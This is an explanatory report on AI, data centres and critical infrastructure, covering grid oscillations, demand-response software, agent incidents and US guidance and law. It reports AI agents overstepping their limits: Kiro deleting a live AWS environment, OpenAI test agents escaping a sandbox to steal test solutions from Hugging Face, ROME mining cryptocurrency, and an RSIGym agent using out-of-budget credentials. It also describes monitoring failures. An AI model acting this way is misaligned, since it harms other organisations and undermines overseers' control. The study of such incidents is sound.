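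The frequencies do overlap, but this has not caused a known disaster so far. In January 2019 a faulty power station in Florida, whose output varied by about 200 MW, set off oscillations that stopped only when the station went offline, but did no serious damage. In Virginia, engineers at the utility Dominion found power swings at about 0.4 Hz and at first took them for a problem with the grid's stability. A year of precise measurements showed that data centres' computing work was rising and falling every two and a half seconds.

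Data-centre owners can smooth the swings in power demand themselves. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta did so at a 150 MW site with 83,000 GPUs. A background program runs pointless calculations on each GPU and backs off when training needs the chip. This removed the swings caused by training and slowed the work by less than 3 per cent, but it wastes electricity. *EasyRider* (2026) proposes putting batteries and capacitors in each rack instead, which would waste less energy but require new hardware.

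### NERC's two alerts

NERC responded to the load losses and the swings with two alerts to grid companies. One of them, *Large Load Interconnection, Study, Commissioning, and Operations* (September 2025), recommended that the companies set performance requirements for large customers, obtain accurate models of them, and study how much load a single fault could remove. The replies showed that most companies lacked adequate procedures for computational loads.

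NERC then moved to its highest level of alert. On 4 May 2026, its *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026) set out seven "essential actions", several of which address what went wrong in Virginia. Planners should collect each data centre's backup-power settings, including when and how it reconnects, and should repeat their studies if the owner changes the settings or converts the site to AI training. Transmission companies should install fault recorders and work with data centres to keep them connected through ordinary faults. Grid operators should have a direct line to the people running the sites. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) explained that the problem is urgent because losses and oscillations develop within seconds, leaving operators little or no time to respond.

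Despite their name, the essential actions were not mandatory. Companies had to acknowledge the alert and report on their progress by 3 August 2026, but faced no penalty if they did nothing more. NERC sent the alerts to grid companies because its standards did not cover data centres, although data centre owners control the settings. The 3,800 MW loss came twelve days before the reporting deadline. NERC's board adopted its first standards for computing loads on 26 October, but they are not yet enforceable. PJM does not expect requirements for staying connected through voltage dips until 2027.

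### Cutting an AI cluster's power on request

Software that controls computing work can also help a grid. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of a system called Emerald Conductor on 256 GPUs in an Oracle data centre in Phoenix, Arizona. Two local utilities set the target. For three hours of peak demand on both 1 and 3 May 2025, the cluster had to use 25 per cent less power than its average. It had to reach that level gradually over 15 minutes, and could not exceed its earlier power use afterwards.

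The team first measured how each job's speed depended on its power, and sorted the jobs by how much delay their users would accept. Jobs in the strictest class were not allowed to slow down, while those in the most flexible class could lose up to half their average speed over several hours. A simulator then predicted the effects of different combinations of lowering the GPUs' power limits, pausing jobs, and giving jobs fewer GPUs. Emerald Conductor carried out a combination that met the target and kept every job within its allowed slowdown.

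The cluster met the utilities' requirements in both events. The team also re-enacted a Californian emergency from August 2020, and in this test the cluster cut its power by 15 per cent and then by another 10. Across 33 experiments with 212 jobs, no job slowed by more than its class allowed. The simulator's power predictions were typically off by about 4.5 per cent.

The trial shows that the method works on a small cluster with suitable jobs. At their rated 400 watts each, 256 GPUs use about 102 kilowatts, so a 25 per cent cut saves about 26 kilowatts. The 2024 loss in Virginia was nearly 60,000 times as large as that cut. The team measured only the GPUs' power, not that of the cooling or the whole site, and knew the jobs in advance. Most of the authors work for Emerald AI, which makes the software. A follow-up, *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (2026), added faster cuts and moved work between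 sites, but used a cluster of only 130 kilowatts.

The mix of jobs also limits how far a site can cut its power use. In one of the test mixes, 14 of the 32 machines ran jobs that could not slow down. If all the machines drew equal power, the other 18 had to cut theirs by 44 per cent to reduce the total by 25 per cent. A site that mostly answers live requests from users might have too little flexible work to meet the target.

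None of this would have helped in July 2024, because backup equipment acts in milliseconds and the Phoenix cluster took 15 minutes to act. A planned cut is useful because operators know in advance how large it will be and when it will start and end, so they can adjust generation to match. Savalia argues that data centres will struggle to sell this service to grid operators who have just seen them drop 3,000 MW without being asked.

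Software of this kind also needs a fallback that suits the grid. In Meta's system for limiting GPU power, each machine returns to a preset limit if it stops receiving a regular signal from the controller. That limit protects the building's circuit breakers, but during a shortage it could still allow more power than the grid can supply. A controller failure would then end the reduction in power use early.

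If many companies adopt such software, their combined response could also overcorrect a shortage. Suppose region A is 100 MW short of power, and ten companies each have 100 MW of computing there that they could move to region B. If all ten systems receive the same warning and move everything, demand falls by 1,000 MW in A and rises by 1,000 MW in B. B may then be short, and the systems may move the work back. Each company needed to move only 10 MW, which the grid operator could arrange by assigning each a share of the cut or by limiting how much work each may move in an hour.

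## Agents acting on live computing systems: Amazon in 2025 and OpenAI in 2026

In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing division, let an AI agent called Kiro change a live system. Kiro, which uses a language model to write and run code, chose to delete the environment the system ran in and rebuild it, and the system was interrupted for 13 hours. An engineer has to install AlphaEvolve's programs, but Kiro had enough access to apply its own changes. Seven months later, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems.

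### The interruption at Amazon

The Financial Times reported the December episode in February 2026, citing four people familiar with it, and Amazon published a rebuttal the next day. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* covers the newspaper's report and includes a full statement from AWS. The newspaper and Amazon agree on much of what happened but disagree about the cause.

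The interruption affected one service, AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers their cloud computing spending, in one of AWS's two regions in mainland China, out of 39 regions worldwide. Customers there may have been unable to check their costs, but their own programs and data stayed available. Amazon said it received no inquiries about the interruption and called it brief, but did not give its own figure for how long it lasted.

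The public accounts describe Kiro's task only loosely. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervention. Deleting an environment (the servers, settings and connections a program needs) and recreating it is a common remedy in cloud computing. This may mean a few minutes' delay on a test copy, but on a live system customers have to wait until the rebuild is finished.

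Kiro could do this because AWS treated it as an extension of the engineer and gave it the same permissions, according to the Financial Times. Amazon said the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected. The engineer also did not need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require for such changes. By default, Kiro asks for authorisation before each action, but users can configure which actions it may take. Amazon did not say in its statements whether the engineer had changed that setting or had approved the deletion. If the engineer approved it, reviewing each action did not prevent the deletion.

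The newspaper also reported a second outage, involving another Amazon tool, Q Developer. Amazon first said this incident had not affected a customer-facing AWS service, and then called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false".

### Whether "user error" rules out agent error

Amazon blamed user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and called it a coincidence that an AI tool was involved. It argued that a person or any other developer tool with the same role could have done the same damage. Gizmodo accepted that a person could have made the mistake but pointed out that in this case an agent did.

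Amazon is right that the permissions were too broad, but the agent also made a bad choice, and the interruption required both errors. Kiro could not have deleted the environment with a narrower role, and even with the broad one it would have done no harm if it had chosen a better remedy. A second reviewer might also have stopped the deletion.

*An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes a smaller case of the same combination, in which the engineer Alexey Grigorev used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to update a website. Because Grigorev had made a setup mistake on a new laptop, the automation misidentified what was real and what was safe to delete. It erased the live site, including a database with years of course material. Grigorev later recovered the database with help from AWS. He said afterwards that letting the agent make and carry out the changes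 had removed checks that should have prevented the deletion.

Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. Testing this would require comparing how many of every thousand changes made by agents and by people are harmful, and Amazon has not published those figures. Even if the rates were equal, agents could do more harm in total by making more changes. Suppose one change in 10,000 deletes something live. Engineers making 1,000 changes a month would cause a deletion about once every ten months, while agents making 20,000 changes a month would cause about two a month.

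After the December event, AWS introduced staff training and mandatory peer review for access to live systems. AWS treated the problem as one of access, but these measures also restore a check on the agent's choices. The strength of that check depends on details AWS left out. The Stack noted that AWS did not specify who counts as a peer, or whether it meant access for an agent. A single approval of general access might cover hundreds of later changes, but if each change had needed approval, a second person would have seen the words "delete and recreate".

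Review also has weaknesses, as an incident at Amazon's shopping site showed in March 2026. The site had four serious failures in a week, one of which kept customers from checking out or seeing prices for six hours. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reports that an internal document had named AI-assisted changes as a factor in a pattern of incidents, and that someone deleted the reference before a meeting about the incidents. Amazon replied that none of the incidents involved code written by AI and only one involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that an agent had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

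That engineer could have caught the mistake only by checking the advice against another source. One Amazon engineer told Nolan that people relied on AI so heavily that they had essentially stopped reviewing the code. According to Roytburg, a senior executive promised staff "controlled friction" for changes to the most important parts of the site, though Amazon denied introducing new approval rules for engineers who use AI.

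### The larger outage two months earlier

AWS had a far more damaging outage on 19 and 20 October 2025, and traced it to conventional automation. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes what happened. DynamoDB is a database service that many other AWS services depend on. Programs find it through the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory, which turns names into numerical addresses. In each region, a program called the Planner writes plans that list the current addresses. Three copies of a second program, the Enactor, independently put those plans into effect, so that updates continue if one copy fails.

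The outage began in AWS's Northern Virginia region when two Enactors got in each other's way:

1. The first Enactor confirmed that its plan was newer than the one in use, and then ran into long delays.
2. Meanwhile the Planner produced many newer plans, and the second Enactor applied one of them.
3. The first Enactor, relying on its earlier check, overwrote the new plan with its old one.
4. The second Enactor's clean-up routine deleted the old plan as out of date, which removed every address for DynamoDB in the region.

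The first Enactor's check was no longer correct by the time the Enactor acted on it, like the power-flow check on ten-minute-old grid data. The deletion also prevented any Enactor from applying another plan, so the automation could not repair the error. Engineers identified the problem after 50 minutes and restored the addresses after about two and a half hours.

By then the failure had spread. The software that starts new virtual servers had lost its connections to the physical machines. When DynamoDB came back, it tried to reconnect to all of them, but the attempts took so long that they expired and went back into the queue. Engineers had no established procedure for this and got the software working three hours later by limiting new work and restarting parts of the system. Next, a backlog in network settings made working equipment fail its health checks, and automatic failover took some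 of it out of service until engineers switched the failover off. The event lasted about fourteen and a half hours. Callers to businesses that used Amazon's call-centre service heard busy tones or silence.

Part of the recovery also depended on the service that had failed, a circular dependence unrelated to AI. About an hour and a half into the outage, temporary fixes let some internal services reach DynamoDB again and restored tools that the engineers needed to continue repairs.

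Fast, unreviewed automation with access to important systems was therefore a serious risk before anyone used agents. The December interruption was much smaller because of where Kiro was working. The same decision in DynamoDB's live environment could have affected thousands of other programs.

An agent can make choices that nobody wrote in advance. An Enactor could apply a plan or delete one, and its fault was in code that engineers could examine and correct. AWS switched the automation off worldwide until it could fix the fault, and said it would limit how much capacity a single load balancer, which distributes traffic among servers, can remove from service. No programmer had written a rule telling Kiro to delete that environment, so there was no faulty line to repair, and a similar request a week later might have led to a different plan. Faults in conventional software can also go unnoticed,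 as the Enactors' did until the timing was bad enough to trigger it, but engineers can remove them once they understand them. With an agent, they can narrow its access, retrain it or review its actions, but none of these guarantees that it won't make another bad choice within the access it still has.

### OpenAI's test agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI tests how well its models can find and exploit weaknesses in software. For one of these tests, ExploitGym, it switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the most a model could do. The models worked as agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep them off the open internet. In July 2026 some of them got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI (2026), the agents had inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions to the test and broke in to get them.

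OpenAI had several earlier signs of trouble, as the dates in OpenAI's later technical report show.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team observes an agent exchanging messages with others, and internet access that the rules did not allow |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert about an ExploitGym run; on-call staff advise that it need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Agents overload an internal software service until it fails; responders find that agents had taken control of it |
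| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet by a new route |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's live systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion |
| 19–20 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to connect its agents with the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part |

The agents ran code on 41 of the workers that serve Hugging Face's datasets, gained administrator-level control of one computer cluster, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used accounts on four other services. An unreleased research model trained to be persistent and work with other agents did most of this. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, did some of it. The agents went from a single worker to high-level access in several clusters in under 13 hours, so even a daily security review could have come too late to stop them.

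On 19 July, eight days after the compromise began, OpenAI received an alert about unusual activity inside its research systems, rather than about the compromise itself. The company made the connection the next day, by which time Hugging Face had already detected and stopped the intrusion. On 17 July, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to find out whether the incident had affected OpenAI's own data. Without the alert, OpenAI might have taken longer to make the connection.

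The monitoring produced warnings, but staff did not understand what they meant. On 27 June responders traced the suspicious activity to ExploitGym and let the run continue. ExploitGym asks models to attack software, so signs of an attack may have looked like the test working as planned. The warning in early July was harder to ignore because it involved an outage. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the outage prompted the investigation that revealed the compromise. OpenAI took the affected service offline, withdrew the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses it knew about. Tests resumed two days later, and within another day agents had found a different way out.

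The outage is also a case of AI disrupting the computers it works on, because the agents' combined activity made unavailable an internal service they needed to install software for their tasks. On 19 July, agents built on another unreleased model gained administrator control over part of the research computing systems and created connections that could have exposed some of them to the internet.

OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or the availability of its products. Hugging Face rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced its credentials and found no sign that anyone had altered its public models or datasets, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. OpenAI shut down the research model, withdrew ExploitGym and tightened its controls, which slowed its research. Two members of Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July and named the incident as an example.

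OpenAI says the guardrails in its products would have flagged the activity as unsafe, but it deliberately left them out of this test to see what the models could do. Other developers have the same reason to test without guardrails. Most of the public detail comes from OpenAI. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, also examined the models' behaviour and plan to publish their own report.

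### Computing power diverted to cryptocurrency mining

In December's interruption and at Hugging Face, the agents were working on tasks people had given them, but *Let It Flow* (2025) describes an agent that used computers for a purpose nobody had set. A team was training ROME, a language-model agent, by reinforcement learning on servers in Alibaba's cloud. One morning Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from those servers, including traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining.

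The team first suspected a wrong setting or an outside intruder, but the violations recurred across several training runs with no clear pattern in time. When the team compared the firewall's timestamps with its own records, the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The logs showed that the agent had started the actions that caused the traffic. It had used some of the GPUs to mine cryptocurrency and, in another instance, opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer. Neither action was requested in the tasks or needed to complete them.

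The matching timestamps and logs are good evidence that the agent's actions produced the traffic, but weaker evidence of why it took those actions. *Let It Flow* attributes the behaviour to side effects of reinforcement learning, but it describes no experiment that isolates the cause, such as repeating the training with a different reward. It also gives no figure for the computing power lost or the number of episodes involved, so the case shows that such diversion can happen, but not how common it is or how much computing power it takes.

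*RSIGym* (2026) reports a much smaller incident that helps to distinguish whether an action serves the assigned goal from whether the agent has permission to take it. Claude Opus 5 was doing AI research within a fixed budget. It found credentials in its environment that let it use other AI models without the cost counting against that budget, and used them to make 15 requests, which cost about six cents in total. A second AI agent monitoring the run reported this, and the researchers stopped the experiment.

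| Case | Assigned goal | Harmful or forbidden action | Did it serve the goal? | Did the agent have permission? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kiro at AWS | Resolve a problem in a live system | Deleted and recreated the environment | Kiro chose it for that purpose | Its access allowed it |
| *RSIGym* | Do research within a budget | Used models outside the budget | Probably | No |
| OpenAI's test agents | Solve security exercises | Broke into Hugging Face for solutions | Yes, by cheating | No |
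| ROME | Complete training tasks | Mined cryptocurrency | No | No |

When an agent takes a bad action as part of its task, a reviewer who knows the task can compare the action with what the task required. An engineer can see that deleting a live environment is a drastic way to fix a small fault. The OpenAI agents also had a legitimate goal, but a reviewer who checked only whether they had solved the exercises would have recorded a success. A reviewer could approve ROME's finished work and never learn about the mining, because the mining was not part of that work.

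Finding that kind of diversion requires records of what the computers are doing, such as which programs run on each GPU and where they send data. The electricity meter would be little help, because 100 H100 GPUs diverted to mining would draw only about 0.07 MW, far less than the normal power swings of a large training cluster. The cooling system would remove the extra heat as usual. In the ROME case, network traffic revealed the mining, and a program that needed no outside connection might have run for longer.

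Diverted computing can matter to infrastructure even when the motive isn't money. An agent with access to a utility's servers could slow a grid study by using the study's processors for something else, even if it never operated a breaker. Nobody has reported such a case at a US utility.

### The outages of November 2026

Because agents were working in so many live systems, people quickly suspected AI and cyberattacks when a run of failures hit the United States between 11 and 17 November 2026. Officials found no evidence that the outages were connected or that an attack had caused them. The explanations published so far differ by outage.

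| Organisation | Disruption | Reported cause |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Email, Teams and other services | A hidden defect in a network fix, combined with rerouted traffic and reduced capacity |
| Federal Aviation Administration | Nationwide halt to departures for over four hours | A new router that flooded the network with connection signals |
| Workday | Customers' personnel systems | A recovery test that connected to live databases |
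| JPMorgan Chase | Delayed bank transactions | A software bug |
| Apple | App Store, Apple Music and other services | An internal update |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | A network for classified information | Patches, according to the director of national intelligence |

The details of the Microsoft, aviation and Workday failures come from Hindustan Times' *Behind the week of US tech outages*. A router in Arkansas and a recovery test at a software company share no obvious component, which supports the official view. Senator Josh Hawley remained sceptical and said that if it was all a coincidence, it was the greatest in history. But once several large failures had made the news, reporters also listed smaller ones, such as trouble signing in to Marriott's website, that would probably have attracted little attention in another week.

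Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and national security adviser, said there was "zero evidence" of hackers, criminals or a hostile state behind any of the incidents. That leaves open whether an AI tool wrote or installed one of the faulty updates. Microsoft said its outage did not come from AI or agents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?* (2026). A cyberattack hit an unclassified CIA system in the same month, but KSL's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* treats it as separate from the outages.

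AI contributed indirectly to at least one failure, if Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, is right. *Tech outage wave reaches US government, Trump says all is 'fine'* (2026) reports that he blamed the NSA outage on patches for a flaw discovered with AI the month before. The NSA mentioned only routine maintenance. Clayton said that organisations were hurrying to upgrade their systems, and that some systems did not come back as expected or failed to hand over properly to others. Installing patches more slowly would give engineers time to test them, but would also give attackers longer to use the flaws.

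## What US guidance and law ask when AI controls infrastructure

No federal law sets general conditions for letting AI control infrastructure. Federal agencies have instead published advice on AI in operational technology (December 2025) and on AI agents (May 2026). Operators also have binding duties under older rules for the grid, chemical plants and waterworks, whether a person or a program is in control. A 2025 Montana law on computing includes a section on AI-controlled infrastructure, but before passing it, legislators removed a requirement that operators be able to switch the AI off.

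In November 2024, DHS released its voluntary Roles and Responsibilities Framework for AI in critical infrastructure. It divides responsibilities among cloud providers, AI developers, infrastructure operators, civil society and government (Silva, *New Framework to Address AI Implementation in Critical Infrastructure*, 2024). Operators should maintain strong cybersecurity, protect customers' data when they adapt AI products and be open about how they use AI, according to Security Today's *DHS Releases Framework for Safe, Secure Deployment of AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2024). The later guidance covers equipment in much more detail.

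### The December 2025 principles

Nine agencies from seven countries, including CISA, the NSA and the FBI, wrote *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (CISA, 2025). They grouped their advice under four principles:

1. Understand AI. Operators should learn how it can fail, train their staff and preserve manual skills.
2. Consider whether AI suits the task. They should compare it with established technology, protect plant data and find out what AI their suppliers have built into equipment.
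3. Establish governance and assurance. They should assign responsibility and test the AI before and after it goes live.
4. Build in oversight and fail-safes. They should monitor the AI, involve people in critical decisions and plan for its failure.

The agencies almost always write what operators "should" do. They occasionally write "must", for example about agreeing responsibilities with suppliers, but a disclaimer makes every action voluntary. An operator that ignores the principles therefore breaks no law unless another rule requires the same precaution.

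The agencies' firmest advice is that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in operational technology, because they can produce plausible but false answers. Safety here means physical safety, such as keeping a tank from overflowing. The agencies expect language models to be used mostly in business networks, on data exported from the plant, and predictive machine learning to be used closer to the equipment. At the waterworks, a language model could draft a maintenance schedule but shouldn't decide whether to bypass the float switch. Honeywell's system comes fairly close to following this advice, since experts check the responses its language model prepares before operators can use them. It is less clear whether the California ISO's outage agents do. People there decide on every request, but an agent can still influence a decision by failing to flag a dangerous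 outage.

The advice on human oversight is less strict. The agencies say operators should "limit" active control by AI without a human in the loop, because a problem can escalate before anyone notices it. They don't specify which decisions are critical or how long an AI may run without review. Where AI changes the control logic, they suggest safety thresholds or other sensors to bring in a person. For example, the waterworks could let an AI choose setpoints until a second gauge differed from the first by more than 20 centimetres, then make it wait for an operator. This would have detected the stuck gauge and given operators far less work than approving 288 setpoints a day.

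The agencies also want every process that uses AI to be able to return to conventional automation or manual control. They say operators should set thresholds for abandoning the AI and include AI failures in their emergency procedures. When buying a product, operators should ask whether it can run without a constant connection to the supplier's cloud and whether they can turn off its AI features. CISA and its partners don't specify how often to practise the changeover, though practice matters most where a person has to take over. At the ENEOS Materials column in Japan, for example, switching off the AI is safe only if someone on shift can still set the valves by hand.

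Testing should start away from the live plant. Engineers can run quick trials in crude simulations, then connect real control hardware to a simulated process, before they try the AI in production. Operators should also know how the number of false alarms compares with the number of real faults, because the detection rate alone can make a tool seem much more useful than it is. The agencies use the example of an AI that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. Suppose that 1 generator in 100 fails in any 30-day period, and that the AI detects 90 per cent of failures but wrongly flags 5 per cent of healthy machines. Among 1,000 generators, it correctly flags 9 and wrongly flags about 50, so about 85 per cent of its alarms are false.

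The principles include little guidance on what an AI should optimise. An operator could follow them closely and still reward a pump controller only for keeping the electricity bill low, without accounting for wear on the motor.

### How the principles apply to data-centre cooling

The guidance covers data-centre cooling because CISA uses a definition of operational technology that includes building management systems. Google's 2018 controller already had much of what the agencies later recommended, including local checks on its instructions, backup rules and a human override. But it changed settings every five minutes without approval. It is debatable whether this fits the advice to "limit" such control, though Google could argue that the controller's narrow operating range is a limit.

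The cloud connection conflicts more clearly with the guidance. The agencies prefer designs that push data out of the plant's network without giving the AI a permanent way back in. That works for Phaidra's advisory product Prism, which reads data and can't change anything. A controller in the cloud has to send instructions back, so its owner can't follow this advice fully. The owner could run the controller on site, as the Big West refinery does, or accept only a short list of setpoints within fixed ranges through the connection. The second option still leaves attackers a route into the plant but limits what they can do with it.

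Learning on live equipment also fits awkwardly with the guidance. The agencies recommend updating models with new plant data, but also refining them in simulation before deployment. Phaidra's controller keeps learning on the machines it cools. An operator could follow both recommendations by testing each updated version in a simulator before deploying it, though this would slow learning. BCOOLER's experiments on real chillers would be harder to replace with simulation, because the old data contained too little variation to build a good simulator.

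An owner can also follow the advice on fallbacks and still make the fallback inadequate later. In the earlier example, a PID loop that overshoots by 5°C was safe with coolant at 45°C but not at 49°C. The agencies recommend keeping a fallback but don't discuss how an optimiser can use up the margin the fallback needs. An operator would have to repeat the changeover test every time it raised the target.

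### The May 2026 guidance on agents

Five months later, CISA and the NSA co-wrote the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) with agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It is mainly about language-model agents, so much of it barely applies to a learned controller that can only choose water temperatures. The agencies sort the risks into five groups and illustrate them with invented cases.

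| Risk group | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than its task needs | An intruder takes over a minor tool and uses a purchasing agent's access to approve payments |
| Design and configuration | Software checks permissions once and keeps relying on the result | A customer-support agent goes on using account functions after an attacker compromises one of its components |
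| Behaviour | An agent meets its goal in a harmful way | An agent told to maximise a system's running time turns off security updates to avoid restarts |
| Structural | Errors spread between connected agents and tools | One agent invents a result and others accept it as true |
| Accountability | Nobody can trace which decision caused the harm | Several agents handle a payment and each keeps only part of the record |

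These groups overlap in some of the agencies' scenarios. In one, a company gives an agent write access to all its files so that the agent can install software updates. A malicious insider asks the agent to apply an update and also clean up the firewall's logs, and it does both. The agent behaves badly by following the request, but it can delete the logs only because the company has given it too much access.

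The guidance advises giving each agent its own identity and only the access its current task needs. Credentials should expire when the task ends, and software should check permission for every request. An agent should not be able to extend its own access. Like the operational technology principles, these are recommendations, and CISA (2026) presented them as such when it announced the guidance.

Operators should start agents on clearly defined, low-risk tasks and expand their access gradually as evidence accumulates, cutting it back after failures. They should also classify each kind of action by its likely impact and whether anyone can undo it. A person should approve actions where a mistake would cause serious harm, such as resetting a system or deleting important records. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

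An incident in Australia showed why reversibility matters even for a trivial task. In August 2026, ABC News reported that an AI assistant had altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes for its user, and had removed another customer from a waiting list. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) noted that the agent could not reverse the removal. An assessor would probably have rated the task low-risk beforehand, but the risk came from what else the agent could do in the booking system.

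The most reasonable reading of the agencies' guidance is that operators should begin with low-risk tasks and add controls if they go further. The agencies advise using agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks", but they also recommend human approval for high-stakes actions, which would be unnecessary if agents did only low-risk tasks. They also observe that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and support mission-critical work. Taken literally, the low-risk restriction would keep agents out of much of the infrastructure work already under way, and a cautious utility could use it to turn down a supplier's proposal.

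### What it would have changed at Amazon

Kiro deleted a live environment at AWS in December 2025, before the agencies published this guidance. Their advice on permissions addresses the main fault Amazon acknowledged. Kiro had an engineer's access, which was broader than expected. If Kiro had had its own identity, AWS could have let it restart the environment but not delete it.

The advice on approval also applies, since deleting an environment closely resembles the resets and deletions on the agencies' list. Kiro already asked for authorisation by default, but users could change that setting. The agencies leave the choice to "system designers or operators", and an engineer who turns off the prompts could claim to be the operator. To close this gap, a company would have to prevent individual engineers from changing the setting for live systems.

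Reversibility can also be the wrong test. AWS got its environment back, but it took 13 hours. A better classification would include how long the reversal takes and what customers lose in the meantime. The same deletion would then be routine on a test copy but need approval on a live service.

Both sets of guidance recommend logs that distinguish an AI's actions from people's. Such a log should show whether the engineer approved the deletion Kiro made. Amazon has not made that public.

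The guidance would have helped less with OpenAI's test agents. The agencies recommend testing agents in a sandbox, which OpenAI did, but the agents got out. The agencies also suggest that unusual behaviour should trigger a pause as well as an alert, which is more useful here. On-call staff at OpenAI let the run continue after the alert of 27 June. With an automatic pause, they would have had to justify restarting it, though a cybersecurity test produces so much suspicious activity that staff might soon have turned the pause off.

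### Rules that already bind operators

The electricity grid has the most developed binding rules. Congress made reliability standards enforceable in 2005. NERC writes them, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them, and a company that breaks one can face a penalty of more than $1 million a day. Schlottmann points out in *Integrating AI into Compliance Programs* that AI does not change these companies' basic obligations. If an agent overlooks a dangerous combination of outages, the grid operator is still responsible.

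NERC requires companies to staff real-time control positions with certified operators, so a transmission company can't leave its control room to an agent. The rule doesn't require a person to approve every action, and automatic generation control has long worked without such approval.

NERC's security standards also require companies to authorise and document software changes on important control systems. This suits programs that change a few times a year. A company whose model retrained itself every night would have to authorise 365 changes a year, or argue that updating the model's weights is not a software change. The standards do not cover most local distribution networks, which state regulators oversee.

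The process safety standard that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued in 1992 applies to sites, such as chemical plants and refineries, with large enough quantities of flammable or highly hazardous chemicals. Employers must write down safe operating limits, analyse the hazards at least every five years and maintain alarms, sensors and interlocks. Before changing a process's technology, equipment or procedures, they must examine how the change affects safety and train the workers involved. The Environmental Protection Agency has similar rules to protect people living nearby.

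Connecting a learned controller to a US refinery would very likely count as such a change, but it is less clear whether retraining the controller would. Big West's team retrained a model after the feed to its catalytic cracker changed. Retraining can make the controller's choices quite different even if the equipment and the limits on those choices stay the same. OSHA exempts a replacement in kind, such as swapping a worn valve for an identical one, but it wrote the standard long before anyone had to decide whether a retrained network qualifies. An employer could reasonably treat retraining as a change whenever the new version behaves differently in tests.

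Running closer to a limit may escape review altogether. If the documented limit on a tower's load is 97 per cent, an AI can raise the usual load from 90 to 96 per cent without changing that limit, even though operators then have less time to respond to a fault.

Water utilities have lighter duties. A 2018 law requires those that serve more than 3,300 people to assess the risks to their automated systems every five years and update their emergency plans. An AI that controls pumps belongs in that assessment, but the utility doesn't need anyone's permission to install it. No comparable federal safety rule governs how a data centre controls its cooling.

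### Montana's missing off switch

*Senate Bill No. 212* (2025), as introduced in Montana by Senator Daniel Zolnikov, required anyone who used AI to control critical infrastructure to be able to disable the AI's control and return to human control "within a reasonable amount of time". They also had to have a fallback that could keep the facility running without the AI, and to review and test their plans every year.

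A committee amendment, which Zolnikov requested, replaced the shutdown duty with a risk management policy. The governor signed the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) on 16 April 2025, and it took effect immediately. The operator must develop a reasonable policy "after deploying the system" and consider a recognised framework for managing AI risks, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Act does not require an off switch, a fallback or a test. It also sets no deadline for the policy and specifies no regulator or penalty.

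| | Montana bill as introduced | Montana law | Ohio bill, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to disable the AI and return to human control | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Fallback | Required, with a yearly test | Not required | Not required |
| Timing of risk policy | Not stated | After the AI is in use | Before, or within a reasonable time after |
| Recognised AI risk frameworks | Not mentioned | Operator must consider one | Policy must conform to one |
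| AI covered | Any machine-learning system that controls a facility wholly or partly | Only AI that makes or substantially influences a "consequential decision" | Any that controls a facility, except for minor or preparatory tasks and some security tools |

The Act does not define "consequential decision". According to Mondaq's *Artificial Intelligence Legislative Update*, Colorado's 2024 AI law uses the same phrase for decisions about a person's access to jobs, loans, housing and similar opportunities. If a Montana court adopted that meaning, an AI that set valves or pump speeds would fall outside the Act. The court would have good reason to reject that meaning, because it would leave the infrastructure section applying to almost nothing. Until a court decides, an operator can't be sure that the duty covers its controller.

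Other parts of the Act could weaken the duty further. A plan prepared under federal requirements counts as compliance, so a refinery might rely on a federal safety plan that barely mentions AI. CISA and its partners also note that current international AI standards mostly suit office computing, so an operator that consults a recognised framework may find little about its equipment.

The Act's main purpose is to protect private computing from government restrictions, which must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling interest. The original bill listed the ability to shut down AI-controlled infrastructure as one such interest. The enacted version replaced that with a risk management policy. A county or state agency that wanted to require an off switch would have to show that the requirement met the Act's test for restrictions, though the legislature could change the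 law.

Some accounts of Montana's law still include the shutdown requirement, which legislators removed. Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025) labels the bill as requiring shutdowns. *Right to compute moves forward in other states*, from the Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank in Michigan, lists a shutdown mechanism and an annual review among the law's requirements. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* correctly reports the removal.

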